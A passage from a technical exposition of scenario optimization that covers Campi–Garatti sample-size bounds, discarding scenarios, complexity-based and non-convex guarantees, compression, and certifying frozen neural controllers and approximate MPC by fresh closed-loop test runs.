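In the fully supported case, multiplying the integrand in the last step of the proof by C(N, d) gives the probability density of V(θ*). V(θ*) has a Beta distribution with parameters d and N − d + 1, the same distribution as the d-th smallest of N random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

The mean of V is d/(N + 1), so the 2005 bound on the average holds with equality. For the strip, the mean is 3/1,651, or about 0.18%, with a standard deviation of about 0.10%, so a typical strip misses far less than 1% of the distribution. The level ε = 0.01 is more than five times the mean because V may exceed it in at most one in 100,000 data sets. The formula depends only on N and d, which is why the distribution of V in the medical example did not change when the patient population did.

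### Sample sizes

Campi and Garatti compare their theorem with the 2006 bound for d = 10 and β = 10⁻⁵. The smallest sufficient numbers of scenarios are:

| ε | N, 2008 theorem | N, 2006 bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 285 | 579 |
| 0.05 | 581 | 1,344 |
| 0.025 | 1,171 | 3,035 |
| 0.01 | 2,942 | 8,675 |
| 0.005 | 5,895 | 18,943 |
| 0.0025 | 11,799 | 41,008 |
| 0.001 | 29,513 | 112,686 |

The 2008 bound requires close to 29.5/ε scenarios. Its advantage over the older bound grows from a factor of two to almost four as ε decreases, because the older bound includes a factor of C(N, d), the number of candidates, which increases with N. For ε = 0.01, the requirement fell from about 100 million scenarios in 2005 to 8,675 and then to 2,942 in 2008.

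For quick estimates, Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give an explicit formula:

N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + d).

With d = 10, ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵, the explicit formula gives 4,303 scenarios, about 46% more than necessary. Calafiore replaces d with d − 1, which lowers this to 4,103. The formula that Alamo and colleagues derived for tests with k failures also applies, with k = d − 1, and gives 3,491. In all of these, N is within a modest constant factor of (d + ln(1/β))/ε, so the terms for the number of variables and the confidence are added rather than multiplied. Going from β = 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ at ε = 0.01 adds 2,303 scenarios to the explicit formula for any d.

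### A small robust design

Campi and colleagues apply the formula to a system whose output y responds to a control input u and a random disturbance w:

yₜ₊₁ = a·yₜ + b·uₜ + c₁·wₜ + c₂·wₜ₋₁.

The controller measures the disturbance w and counteracts it with uₜ = k₁·wₜ + k₂·wₜ₋₁ to make the long-run variance of y small. If the engineer knew the four system parameters, setting k₁ = −c₁/b and k₂ = −c₂/b would cancel the disturbance completely. But in the example, these parameters depend on two unknown numbers between −1/3 and 1/3, through exponentials, sines and cosines.

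For each fixed system, the variance is a convex quadratic function of k₁ and k₂, so the theorem applies. The scenario program minimizes η subject to the variance being at most η in every sampled system, so d = 3. With ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, the explicit formula gives N = 5,206, although about 2,900 samples would be enough to satisfy the theorem itself. Sampling the two unknown parameters uniformly and solving the program gave k₁ = −0.50, k₂ = −0.53 and η = 1.16. With confidence 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, the variance therefore exceeds 1.16 for at most 1% of the square of possible parameter pairs.

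The nominal system, with both unknown numbers at zero, has a = 0.45, b = 1, c₁ = 0.2 and c₂ = 0.5. For this system, the nominal design of k₁ = −0.2 and k₂ = −0.5 achieves zero variance, while the robust design has a variance of about 0.12. But a is close to 0.95 almost everywhere else in the square. At (−0.21, −0.32), which Campi and colleagues simulate, their formulas give a variance of about 2.1 for the nominal design and 0.09 for the robust one.

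### A network with 100,000 weights

Suppose the drone's controller is a network with 100,000 weights and that, contrary to fact, its training were a convex program. For large d, the required N approaches d/ε. With ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵, the theorem requires about 10.1 million flights, or 19 years of flying at one minute per flight. Choosing a larger β would barely help, since in the fully supported case the mean of V is d/(N + 1), which is 0.0099 after 10.1 million flights. With one million flights, the mean would be 0.1. With fewer than 100,000, the sum equals 1 and there is no guarantee. If the same network were frozen before testing, 1,146 fresh flights without a failure would give the same guarantee.

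Real training also violates the theorem's assumptions. The requirement g(θ, δ) ≤ 0 is not convex in the weights of a typical network, so the number of support constraints can exceed d. Training also usually stops at a decision that works well enough, while the theorem covers only the exact optimum. The finite-list bound avoids both problems but would require about 221 million flights at 32 bits per weight.

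The solution of a convex problem with d variables depends on at most d scenarios, and may depend on far fewer. An engineer who discards a few scenarios to improve performance needs a larger sample to keep the same guarantee. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) first compute the solution, then set the guarantee from the number of scenarios it depends on. Their approach does not require convexity.

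## Discarding scenarios to obtain a less conservative solution

A scenario program has to satisfy every sampled scenario, so a few extreme ones can determine the design. Campi and Garatti (2010), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, demonstrate this with 2,000 data points from a source they treat as unknown. They look for the narrowest strip around a cubic curve that contains all the points, with d = 5 variables (four coefficients and the width). The strip is 6.08 wide. They then remove points one by one to make it narrower. After ten removals the width is 4.32, so discarding 0.5% of the data narrowed the strip by 29%. After 90 removals the width is 2.06.

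A narrower strip misses more new points. The guaranteed limit on V rises from 1.7% with no removals to 3.1% after 10 and 9.7% after 90. The engineer can compare these limits with the widths and choose a compromise.

Enforcing every scenario is a poor way to solve a chance-constrained problem even when data are plentiful. Suppose the task is to find the smallest θ that a random number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, exceeds with probability at most ε = 0.2. The best answer is 0.8. With N = 15 and no removals, θ is the largest of the 15 samples. V then exceeds 0.2 with a probability of only 3.5%, but θ is about 0.94 on average, and a larger sample would push it closer to 1. Campi and Garatti show that N = 552 with the 93 largest samples removed carries the same risk of exceeding 0.2. The average θ is then 0.83, much closer to the best answer. (Conformal prediction sets its thresholds in a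 similar way, from one of the largest values in a sample.)

### The bound for any removal rule

Let k be the number of discarded scenarios. Under the assumptions of the convex scenario theorem, the solution computed from the remaining N − k scenarios satisfies V ≤ ε with confidence 1 − β if

C(k + d − 1, k) · Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ⁺ᵈ⁻¹ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β.

An early version of the result appeared in *Chance-constrained optimization via randomization* (2008), and Calafiore derived the same bound independently. When k = 0, the result reduces to the theorem without discarding.

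The engineer may use any removal rule, provided that the final solution violates every discarded scenario with probability 1. A rule that removed only inactive constraints would break this condition, but the engineer can check whether the condition holds and, if it doesn't, remove other scenarios instead. Calafiore also requires that the rule not depend on the order of the scenarios. For programs that may be infeasible, d + 1 again replaces d.

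The proof shows why the choice of rule doesn't matter. Before looking at the data, fix one group I of k scenarios, and let θ_I be the solution computed from the other N − k. By the theorem without discarding, V(θ_I) is at worst distributed like a Beta variable with parameters d and N − k − d + 1. The scenarios in I had no influence on θ_I, so they act as fresh tests. If V(θ_I) = v, then θ_I violates all k of them with probability vᵏ. The probability that θ_I violates its whole group and also has V > ε is therefore at most

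d · C(N − k, d) · ∫ vᵏ · vᵈ⁻¹ (1 − v)ᴺ⁻ᵏ⁻ᵈ dv, with v running from ε to 1.

Whatever rule the engineer uses, the final solution is one of the θ_I that violate every scenario in their group. Summing the integral over all C(N, k) possible groups therefore covers every rule, and the sum simplifies to the left side of the bound.

The factor C(k + d − 1, k) counts the solutions among which a discarding rule can choose. In a fully supported problem, there are exactly that many groups of k scenarios whose removal gives a solution that violates all k. For example, finding the shortest interval that contains a sample of random numbers is a problem with d = 2. To discard k numbers that all end up outside the interval, the engineer can remove the j smallest and the k − j largest, for any j from 0 to k. This gives k + 1 candidate intervals, which matches C(k + 1, k) = k + 1.

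Each candidate on its own satisfies the bound without the factor, but the engineer picks one after seeing the data, and the pick may be unfavourable. For example, if the numbers are uniform between 0 and 1, V equals one minus the length of the interval, so the shortest candidate, which the engineer wants, always has the largest V.

Campi and Garatti also prove that no bound valid for all problems and all removal rules can be smaller than the binomial sum without the factor.

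### Which scenarios to remove

The choice of removal rule affects the objective value but not the guarantee. Calafiore describes three rules, including greedy removal and one based on Lagrange multipliers. Greedy removal tries deleting each active constraint, discards the one whose deletion lowers the objective value most, and repeats. This typically requires solving kd + 1 convex programs. The multiplier rule removes the constraint with the largest Lagrange multiplier each time and requires only k + 1 programs. The solver returns these multipliers with the solution, and they measure how fast the objective value would fall if each constraint were loosened slightly.

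Optimal removal finds the group of k scenarios whose deletion lowers the optimal objective value most. With N = 577, k = 10 and d = 5, trying every group would require solving about 10²¹ programs. A search method that Calafiore cites reduces this to at most 1.4 billion. Greedy removal requires 51, and the multiplier rule requires 11.

The engineer can also choose k after comparing the results, though this slightly lowers the confidence. For the cubic strip, Campi and Garatti computed ten limits on V, for k = 0, 10, …, 90, each with β = 10⁻¹⁰. All ten limits hold simultaneously with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, so the engineer can pick any of the ten strips and rely on its limit with that confidence.

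### A cascade that avoids the factor

Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos (2022), in *On the Exact Feasibility of Convex Scenario Programs With Discarded Constraints*, remove the factor by prescribing the removal rule. Their scheme solves the program with all N scenarios, discards the d support constraints together, solves again, and continues until k scenarios are gone. If a stage has fewer than d support constraints, the scheme makes up the number with the lowest-numbered scenarios still in the program, using an arbitrary numbering. The final solution then satisfies V ≤ ε with confidence 1 − β if

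Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ⁺ᵈ⁻¹ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β.

The improvement is possible because a fixed rule determines which scenarios are discarded. The k discarded scenarios and the d from the last stage are enough to reproduce every intermediate solution. Romao and colleagues construct a set of decisions and scenarios for which these k + d scenarios are the only group of that size that is sufficient, and a theorem from learning theory then gives the binomial sum.

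The scheme requires k to be a multiple of d. As in Calafiore's theorem, every stage must also be non-degenerate, meaning that the support constraints alone determine the solution. Under these conditions, the final solution does not have to violate every discarded scenario.

The bound is exact if two conditions hold: every stage is fully supported, and any scenario that supports a stage is violated by every solution that could be computed from d of the other scenarios left at that stage. The shortest-interval problem meets both conditions, because each stage removes the smallest and the largest number and every later interval lies strictly between them. Romao and colleagues show that full support alone is not enough by giving a fully supported example in two variables in which the final solution satisfies one of the discarded constraints. They give no general method for checking the second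 condition.

### How many scenarios discarding costs

Take d = 5, ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁹. For k = 10 the factor is C(14, 10) = 1,001, so the binomial sum up to i = 14 has to be below about 10⁻¹² for an arbitrary removal rule, but only below 10⁻⁹ for the cascade. The smallest sufficient sample sizes, with those for an arbitrary rule taken from Calafiore, are:

| Discarded scenarios k | Factor | N, any removal rule | N, cascade |
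| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 3,134 | 3,134 |
| 10 | 1,001 | 5,980 | 5,067 |
| 50 | 316,251 | 13,370 | 11,142 |

Even a factor of 316,251 adds only about 20% to the sample size, because it only divides β by that number. Most of the increase in N comes from the discarded scenarios. The pattern is the same with ε = 0.1, where an arbitrary rule needs 301, 577 and 1,301 scenarios, and the cascade needs 301, 490 and 1,088.

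The discarded share is well below ε in all these cases. For k = 50 and ε = 0.01, it is 0.37% with an arbitrary rule and 0.45% with the cascade. Campi and Garatti show that the largest permitted share approaches ε as N grows, so with enough data the engineer can discard almost as many scenarios as the chance constraint allows.

For a fixed N, the tighter bound lets the engineer discard more scenarios, but removing them in batches may lower the cost less effectively. Romao and colleagues compared the cascade with greedy removal on a production-planning problem with d = 10 and N = 2,000. At ε = 0.08, the cascade's cost was about 4% better. At ε = 0.03, its bound allowed 18 removals, which the cascade had to round down to 10, and greedy removal did better.

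### Distance from the best possible cost

Let J(ε) be the optimal value of the chance-constrained problem, which is the lowest cost of any decision with V ≤ ε. The discarding bound shows that, with confidence 1 − β, the computed solution is feasible for that problem. Its cost is therefore at least J(ε), but could be far higher.

Little more is known for an arbitrary removal rule. Calafiore proves that the objective value is at most J(ε₁) with the same confidence, where ε₁ is roughly β/(N − k). For k = 50 in the table, ε₁ is about 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the bound is the objective value of a design that tolerates almost no violations.

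Optimal removal gives a much closer comparison. Consider the best decision whose violation probability is at most ε − ν, for some margin ν. It violates about (ε − ν)N of the sampled scenarios, or fewer. If it violates at most k, discarding those scenarios gives a cost no higher than J(ε − ν), so optimal removal does too. Campi and Garatti add the probability that it violates more than k to the discarding bound. If the total is at most β, then with confidence 1 − β the cost lies between J(ε) and J(ε − ν). In the example with uniform random numbers, θ lies between 0.80 and 0.85 with probability 0.86 when N = 552 and k = 93.

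Higher confidence requires far more data. For d = 5 and β = 10⁻⁶, Calafiore lists N = 8,133 scenarios with k = 595 removed as sufficient to place the cost between J(0.1) and J(0.06). Finding the best 595 to remove is intractable in general, and Campi and Garatti describe the result as mainly of theoretical interest. The two values that bound the cost are also unknown and may be far apart. *Uncertainty Partitioning with Probabilistic Feasibility and Performance Guarantees for Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) identifies the lack of explicit performance bounds as a gap in sampling and discarding.

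### Penalties and deleted outliers

An engineer can also tolerate violations by charging for them. Garatti and Campi (2023), in *Scenario optimization with constraint relaxation in a non-convex setup*, study the program

minimize c(θ) + ρ · Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to g(θ, δᵢ) ≤ ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, N,

where c(θ) is the cost, ξᵢ is the amount by which scenario i may exceed its limit, and ρ is the price per unit of excess. A large ρ brings the design close to one that satisfies every scenario, and ρ = 0 ignores the scenarios altogether.

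With discarding, the engineer sets the number of violations, and a discarded scenario has no influence on the final program. If the engineer penalizes violations instead, the penalty weight is set in advance, the optimization determines the number of violations, and the violated scenarios still influence the solution. Suppose one drone flight enters an unsafe zone by a centimetre and another by five metres. Discarding either flight uses one of the k removals, but the penalty for the second is 500 times larger. In both methods, V does not depend on how far a flight enters the zone.

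The discarding bound does not cover the penalized solution, because deleting the violated scenarios and solving again would generally give a different θ. Garatti and Campi instead count the violated scenarios plus any others needed to reproduce the solution, and compute the bound on V from that total. Their result does not require convexity.

It is a mistake to delete outliers and then compute the guarantee as if they had never been sampled. Suppose the engineer removes 90 points from the cubic-strip data, sees that the remaining 1,910 all lie inside the strip, and applies the theorem for the case without discarding, with N = 1,910. With β = 10⁻¹⁰ this gives V ≤ 1.8%, which is almost certainly false, since 4.5% of the original points lie outside the strip. The valid bound is 9.7%. Reporting 4.5% as the failure rate would also be wrong because, as Garatti and Campi warn, the share of violations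 among the points used for the design is a biased estimate of V.

An exclusion rule needs no correction for discarding if it is written before anyone sees the data. If the engineer decides in advance to leave out every flight in winds above 20 metres per second, the remaining flights are still i.i.d., so the ordinary theorem applies with N equal to the number of flights kept. The guarantee then covers only flights in winds up to that speed.

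## Bounds judged from the solution: complexity, non-convex problems and compression

The convex scenario theorem uses d, the largest possible number of support constraints, even when the solution has far fewer. In *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization*, Campi and Garatti (2016) make the guarantee depend on the actual number, k. The engineer solves the problem, finds k by removing the active constraints one at a time and solving again, and then uses k to compute an upper bound on V.

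Campi and Garatti's example is the smallest sphere that contains 1,000 random points in a space of 100 dimensions. The program's 101 variables are the radius and the 100 coordinates of the centre. The solution had only 28 support constraints, the points that lay on the surface of the sphere. With β = 10⁻⁶, the convex theorem gives V ≤ 15.17%, while the bound based on the 28 support constraints gives V ≤ 6.71%. Campi and Garatti generated the points themselves, so they could calculate the true value of V, 3.67%. In 500 repetitions, the number of support constraints varied between 20 and 43, and V never exceeded the corresponding bound.

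### Why k cannot simply replace d

Substituting k = 28 for d in the convex theorem would give 5.97%, but this is not a valid bound, as the case k = 0 shows. The binomial sum in the theorem would then have no terms, which would imply that V is zero with certainty. But k = 0 only means that the best decision without any constraints happened to satisfy all the sampled scenarios. It may still fail in a rare gust that the sample missed. That decision does not depend on the sample, so the zero-failure test applies to it and gives V ≤ 1.37% for N = 1,000.

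The same difficulty arises for larger k. The count comes from the same sample as the solution, so a misleading sample can produce both a small count and a bad solution. Campi and Garatti show that the correction is small, which is consistent with the gap between 5.97% and 6.71%.

### The equation for the limit

The limit on V is a function of k, β and N, written ε̄(k, β, N). For k < N it equals 1 − t, where t is the only number between 0 and 1 that satisfies

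(β/N) · Σₘ₌ₖᴺ⁻¹ C(m, k) tᵐ⁻ᵏ = C(N, k) tᴺ⁻ᵏ.

For k = N the limit is 1. (The 2016 paper divides β by N + 1 and extends the sum to m = N, which barely changes the values.) Adding up the series gives an equivalent condition on ε = ε̄(k, β, N) that is easier to use:

N·ε · C(N, k) εᵏ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ = β · Σᵢ₌ₖ₊₁ᴺ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ.

If a frozen controller with violation probability ε is tested in N runs, N·ε is the average number of failures, and the rest of the left side is the probability of exactly k failures. The sum on the right is the probability of more than k failures, which is almost 1 in practice. For the sphere, ε = 0.0671 gives 67.1 failures on average, and the probability of exactly 28 failures is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. Their product is about 10⁻⁶, as required.

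If all 101 possible support constraints had appeared, the limit would have been 16.3%, slightly worse than the 15.17% from the convex theorem. The new limit is lower than the convex theorem's for counts up to 92. It can't be lower for every count, because the convex theorem is exact for fully supported problems.

### Where the equation comes from

The proof begins as it does for fully supported problems. For each k, let Fₖ(v) be the probability that, in a program with only k scenarios, all k are support constraints and V is at most v. As before, there are C(N, k) ways to choose which k scenarios are the support constraints, and the solution must satisfy the other N − k, so the probability of a false claim is

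Σₖ C(N, k) ∫ (1 − v)ᴺ⁻ᵏ dFₖ(v), with v running over values above ε̄(k, β, N).

Without the restriction on v, the expression covers all data sets and equals 1. The same is true for any number of scenarios m:

Σₖ C(m, k) ∫₀¹ (1 − v)ᵐ⁻ᵏ dFₖ(v) = 1.

For a fully supported problem, these equations determine the distribution of V. Here more than one distribution can satisfy them, so the proof has to cover the worst case. Multiplying each of the equations for m = 0, …, N − 1 by β/N and adding them gives β on the right side. On the left, each value v in the integral for Fₖ has the weight (β/N) · Σₘ C(m, k)(1 − v)ᵐ⁻ᵏ. Above ε̄(k, β, N), this weight is at least C(N, k)(1 − v)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, because ε̄ is the point where the two are equal. The probability of a false claim is therefore at most β.

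### Limits from above and below

The count also shows how small V can be. Garatti and Campi (2019), in *Risk and complexity in scenario optimization*, add a second group of terms to the equation:

C(N, k) tᴺ⁻ᵏ = (β/2N) · Σᵢ₌ₖᴺ⁻¹ C(i, k) tⁱ⁻ᵏ + (β/6N) · Σᵢ₌ₙ₊₁⁴ᴺ C(i, k) tⁱ⁻ᵏ,

where the second sum runs from i = N + 1 to 4N. This equation has two solutions. The smaller t gives an upper limit 1 − t on V, and the larger t gives a lower limit, which is zero if that t exceeds 1. With confidence 1 − β, V lies between the two.

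They illustrate the result with N = 2,000 scenarios, d = 800 variables and 99% confidence. If the engineer counts 400 support constraints, the equation places V between 16.5% and 23.6%. If the count is 100, V lies between 3.3% and 7.0%. The convex theorem gives an upper bound of about 42.5% in both cases, because it uses d = 800 regardless of the count.

In a simulation with 1,000 points in 400 dimensions, Garatti and Campi computed the smallest shift that made a corner-shaped region contain all the points. They solved the problem 100,000 times for each of two point distributions. The distribution of V differed considerably between the two, so no single description of V alone could be accurate for both. But in both cases, the pairs of k and V concentrated in the narrow region that the equation predicts.

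### When support constraints miss what matters

Like the discarding cascade, these results assume that the problem is non-degenerate, meaning that with probability 1 the support constraints alone determine the solution. Suppose instead that a drone can take a left or a right route. The left route is shorter, but two of the recorded flights contain gusts that make it unsafe, so the optimizer chooses the right route. If either flight is removed, the other still rules out the left route, so neither is a support constraint, but removing both changes the solution.

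The useful quantity is then the complexity, which is the size of the smallest group of scenarios that reproduces the solution. In the drone example, that group must include one of the two gusty flights. If the problem is non-degenerate, the complexity equals the number of support constraints.

In convex problems, degeneracy requires an unusual coincidence, such as several constraint boundaries passing through the solution. Garatti and Campi (2024) report in *Non-convex scenario optimization* that degeneracy is close to the norm in non-convex problems. The gusty flights need not be active constraints for the right-hand route, because they exclude a different part of the decision space.

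Without non-degeneracy, lower limits on V are lost. The binomial bound of the convex theorem can also fail, even when the complexity never exceeds d. Garatti and Campi show this with a two-variable problem in which each scenario confines the decision to a curve through the origin. Two scenarios are always enough to reproduce the solution. With N = 2, there is a 0.5 probability that the curves meet only at the origin, which satisfies every scenario, so V = 0. Otherwise, the solution is a second meeting point that violates every other scenario, so V = 1. The convex theorem with d = 2 would limit the probability of V > 0.9 to 0.19, but the true probability is 0.5.

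### A bound for non-convex problems

The first general bound without non-degeneracy came from Campi, Garatti and Ramponi, in *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making*, in 2018. They assume only that a fixed rule turns the scenarios into a decision and that this decision satisfies all of them. If k of the N scenarios are enough to reproduce the decision, then V ≤ ε(k) with confidence 1 − β, where

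(1 − ε(k))ᴺ⁻ᵏ = β / (N · C(N, k)).

The proof extends the candidate-list argument behind the 2006 convex bound to groups of every size. For each k, the probability that at least one of the C(N, k) groups of size k yields a false claim is at most β/N. Summing over k = 0, …, N − 1 bounds the total probability of a false claim by β.

The engineer can find a suitable group by deleting scenarios one at a time, solving again, and keeping each deletion that leaves the decision unchanged. This means solving the problem N more times, which can be slow for a hard non-convex problem. The resulting group may not be the smallest possible, in which case the guarantee is weaker but still valid.

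Campi and colleagues tested the method on a controller that had to bring an uncertain two-dimensional system close to the origin in eight steps, using whole-number inputs between −5 and 5. An earlier theory could guarantee only that at most 511 scenarios would determine the solution, too many for a meaningful bound with N = 1,000. Once the problem was solved, the deletion procedure left three scenarios, for which the formula gives V ≤ 3.9% with β = 10⁻⁶. In 100 repetitions with new samples, the number of scenarios left ranged from three to seven.

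The 2018 formula is loose because it adds the chances of error over all groups separately. The equation for ε̄ reduces to this formula if we keep only the m = k term in its sum. The omitted terms are positive, so ε̄ is at least as good.

Garatti and Campi proved in 2024 that ε̄ remains valid for non-convex problems, with k equal to the complexity, if the decision rule is consistent. Consistency has three parts:

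- The order of the scenarios doesn't matter.
- Adding scenarios that the current decision already satisfies leaves it unchanged.
- Adding at least one scenario that it violates changes it.

Any rule that finds the true optimum and breaks ties in a fixed way meets these conditions. For the whole-number controller, ε̄ lowers the limit from 3.9% to 2.5%. In a simulated non-convex problem with N = 400 and β = 10⁻⁴, Garatti and Campi found complexities between 1 and 9 over 500 runs. At a complexity of 9, the 2018 formula gives a limit of 13.4% and ε̄ gives 7.4%.

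A numerical solver may stop at a decision that is only locally optimal. Adding a scenario can then change its decision even if the first decision already satisfied that scenario, so the solver is not consistent. The older 2018 bound still applies to such a solver as long as its decisions satisfy all the sampled scenarios.

### Compression and preference

Compression schemes, which Littlestone and Warmuth introduced in learning theory in 1986, are an older way to describe decisions that depend on only part of the data. One rule selects a subset of the data, and a second rule rebuilds the decision from this subset. For example, a support vector machine separates two classes of points with a boundary that can be reconstructed from a subset of the points, called the support vectors.

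Campi and Garatti (2023), in *Compression, Generalization and Learning*, base their theory on a property they call preference. A selection rule has this property if adding a scenario never makes it select a subset that was already available but not selected. Equivalently, deleting scenarios outside the selected subset never changes the selection. For example, a rule that selects the largest number from a list of odd length and the smallest from a list of even length lacks the property. It selects 9 from 3, 7 and 9, but if we delete the unselected 3, it selects 7.

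When a rule with this property selects k scenarios, it can be applied again to those k plus one new scenario. With confidence 1 − β, the probability that the selection changes is at most ε̄(k, β, N). The theorem does not require non-degeneracy or knowledge of the distribution P.

To turn this into a bound on V, Campi and Garatti require every violation to change the selection. This holds if the selected scenarios are enough to rebuild the decision and include every sampled scenario that it violates. The count k must therefore include the violated scenarios, as it does for the penalized designs in the previous section.

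With β = 10⁻⁶, the limits on V are:

| Share k/N | 2018 formula, N = 1,000 | ε̄, N = 1,000 | ε̄, N = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.1% | 1.6% | 0.17% |
| 1% | 7.3% | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 20.4% | 9.8% | 6.3% |
| 10% | 31.7% | 16.1% | 11.8% |
| 50% | 75.8% | 59.0% | 53.0% |
| 90% | 96.7% | 94.7% | 91.7% |

ε̄ is never below k/N. As N grows, it approaches k/N from above, and Campi and Garatti show that the gap shrinks at least as fast as √(ln N / N). By comparison, the error in estimating the failure rate of a frozen controller shrinks like 1/√N.

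In October 2026, Garatti and Campi (2026), in *Learning by Compression*, removed the logarithm. They proved that, with confidence 1 − β,

V ≤ k/N + max{1, 2·ln(1/β)}/√N.

Their proof replaces the equal weights β/N in the derivation of ε̄ with a single weight β on the equation for m = N − √N, rounded up to a whole number. So the error shrinks with N at the same rate whether the data are used to design the decision or to test one that was already fixed.

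The new limit is mainly of theoretical interest. For N = 10,000, k = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁶, the more exact function behind it gives 21.7%, while ε̄ gives 11.8%. Garatti and Campi say the new choice is typically less favourable at moderate N.

### Networks that depend on all their data

The results so far are most useful when k is much smaller than N, and there is no reason to expect that for an ordinary neural network. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the training scenarios. Typically every scenario contributes to some of these adjustments, so leaving one out changes the final weights at least slightly. If no smaller group of scenarios reproduces the network, then k = N and ε̄ = 1. Even if a tenth of the scenarios could be left out without changing the network, the bound would hardly improve, as the last row of the table shows.

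Gradient descent also violates the consistency conditions. Adding a flight that the drone already completes safely usually still changes the weights.

A complexity of N can occur whether or not the network is safe. Sometimes V is 1, as with the earlier lookup table of recorded flights. Garatti and Campi give a geometric example, in which the decision is the smallest convex region that contains N points drawn uniformly from a circle's edge. Every point is a corner of the region, so k = N, and a new point falls outside it with probability 1. But a network that flies safely in almost any wind can also have k = N.

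One option is to freeze the network and test it on fresh scenarios. Another is to change the training with the Pick-to-Learn algorithm, which forces compression on any learner by training it on a selected part of the data.

Margin-based bounds are a third answer, and they do not count scenarios at all. Instead, they use how comfortably the decision satisfies the sampled constraints. The simplest case is a requirement that is linear in the decision, g(θ, δ) = ⟨θ, φ(δ)⟩ − b, where φ(δ) is a list of features of the scenario and b is a fixed limit. Suppose that θ has length at most Λ and φ(δ) has length at most R. If every sampled scenario satisfies g(θ, δ) ≤ −γ, for a margin γ > 0 chosen in advance, a standard result in statistical learning theory gives, with confidence 1 − β,

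V ≤ 2ΛR/(γ√N) + √(ln(1/β)/(2N)).

This formula does not depend on d or k, and it holds for any θ within the length limit, optimal or not. With ΛR/γ = 10, N = 100,000 and β = 10⁻⁶, it gives V ≤ 7.2%, even if θ has a million components and depends on every scenario. With the same β, 100,000 fresh tests without a failure would give a bound of about 0.014%.

For deep networks, comparable bounds replace Λ with a quantity that involves the product of the sizes of the layers' weight matrices. This product can grow so quickly with the number of layers that the bound on V exceeds 1 for realistic sample sizes.

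## Certifying trained controllers and perception components by fresh closed-loop runs

If the engineer freezes a network and then tests it on fresh scenarios, each a complete closed-loop run, the number of training scenarios the network depends on no longer matters, and neither does its size. A network with a billion weights needs no more test runs than one with ten, because the network affects the test results only through V.

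Suppose a company installs the frozen controller in a fleet of drones that together make a million flights. After 1,146 test flights without a failure, the company can claim V ≤ 0.01 with β = 10⁻⁵, which allows an average of 10,000 failures per million flights. To bring that average down to one, it would have to show V ≤ 10⁻⁶, which takes about 11.5 million failure-free test flights. Even then, the chance of a million independent flights without a failure could be as low as 37%. Guaranteeing a 99% chance would take about 1.15 billion failure-free test flights.

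β does not average out over the fleet. Every drone carries the same network, so if the test sample was misleading, the whole fleet has a failure rate above ε. The average number of failures doesn't depend on whether the flights are independent. A storm that hits many drones at once makes failures come in clusters, but the average remains at most ε times the number of flights.

### Networks that imitate a predictive controller

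At every step, model predictive control (MPC) uses an optimizer to compute the best sequence of inputs over a fixed number of future steps. It applies the first input and repeats the calculation from the new state. This can be too slow for fast machines or cheap processors, so engineers train networks to imitate the MPC controller.

Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) designed the planner in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* to tolerate errors by the network that imitates it. The planner uses constraints slightly tighter than the real ones, so the system respects the real constraints as long as the applied input is always within η of the planned one. A run passes if the network's input stays within η of the planner's at every state visited until the system reaches a small region around the target, where a simple controller with a proof of stability can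 take over. A passing run is therefore safe for all later time too, which testing only for failures over a fixed period cannot establish.

The example is a simulated chemical reactor with two states and one input, the coolant flow. The flow ranges from 0 to 2, and η is 0.0051. The network was trained on 1.6 million planner decisions, none of which count towards the guarantee. Of N = 34,980 fresh runs from random starting states, 99.87% passed. The Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality then gave ε = 0.01 with β = 0.01. The network took 3 milliseconds per decision, while the planner took 0.71 seconds.

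The inequality gives a looser bound than these data support. About 45 of the runs failed, for which the exact binomial condition gives V ≤ 0.18% at the same β. About 1,000 runs with up to three failures would have been enough to certify 1%. The procedure also adds runs and retests until the network passes, which weakens the stated confidence. This hardly matters here, because a network with V = 1% would fail about 350 times in 34,980 runs rather than 45.

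*Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (2019) applies the method to a robot arm. Its planner has a single error budget, which must cover both the imitation error and the mismatch between the model and the real arm.

A recent successor does without random test runs. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, bound the imitation error at a state x by comparing it with a nearby training state x*:

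error at x ≤ (L₁ + L₂) · ‖x − x*‖ + e.

Here e is the largest error on the training data, and L₁ and L₂ limit how fast the planner's decision and the network's output can change with the state. If the training states lie close enough together, the error stays below η everywhere, and the network inherits the planner's safety and stability. The result has no ε or β and holds with probability 1.

This certificate requires very dense training data. Hertneck and colleagues used a grid with 1,600 points along each of two axes. Alsmeier and colleagues demonstrate their method on a reactor with four states, where the same spacing would take about 6.6 × 10¹² points. The planner's decisions can also jump from one state to the next, so the nearby training point has to lie in the same smooth region as x. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that dense coverage alone does not ensure this and that the engineer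 has to choose the spacing heuristically. They suggest estimating L₁ with methods such as finite differences. If that estimate is too low, the certificate can be wrong, and no β accounts for that risk.

Jumps also cause trouble during training. Suppose a planner can steer around an obstacle on the left or on the right at equal cost, and the training data contain both choices. A network that minimizes the average squared error learns something in between and steers into the obstacle. To address this, Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Consistent Approximate Model Predictive Control*, first learn an approximation of the planner's optimal cost from each state, then train the controller to choose inputs that score well one step ahead. They prove that controllers that exactly minimize this training objective converge to a safe and stabilizing one. A network trained this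 way might go right where the planner goes left. An imitation certificate would then reject it even if it never hits anything, but a test of complete runs against the safety requirement would not.

### Certifying how well a run went

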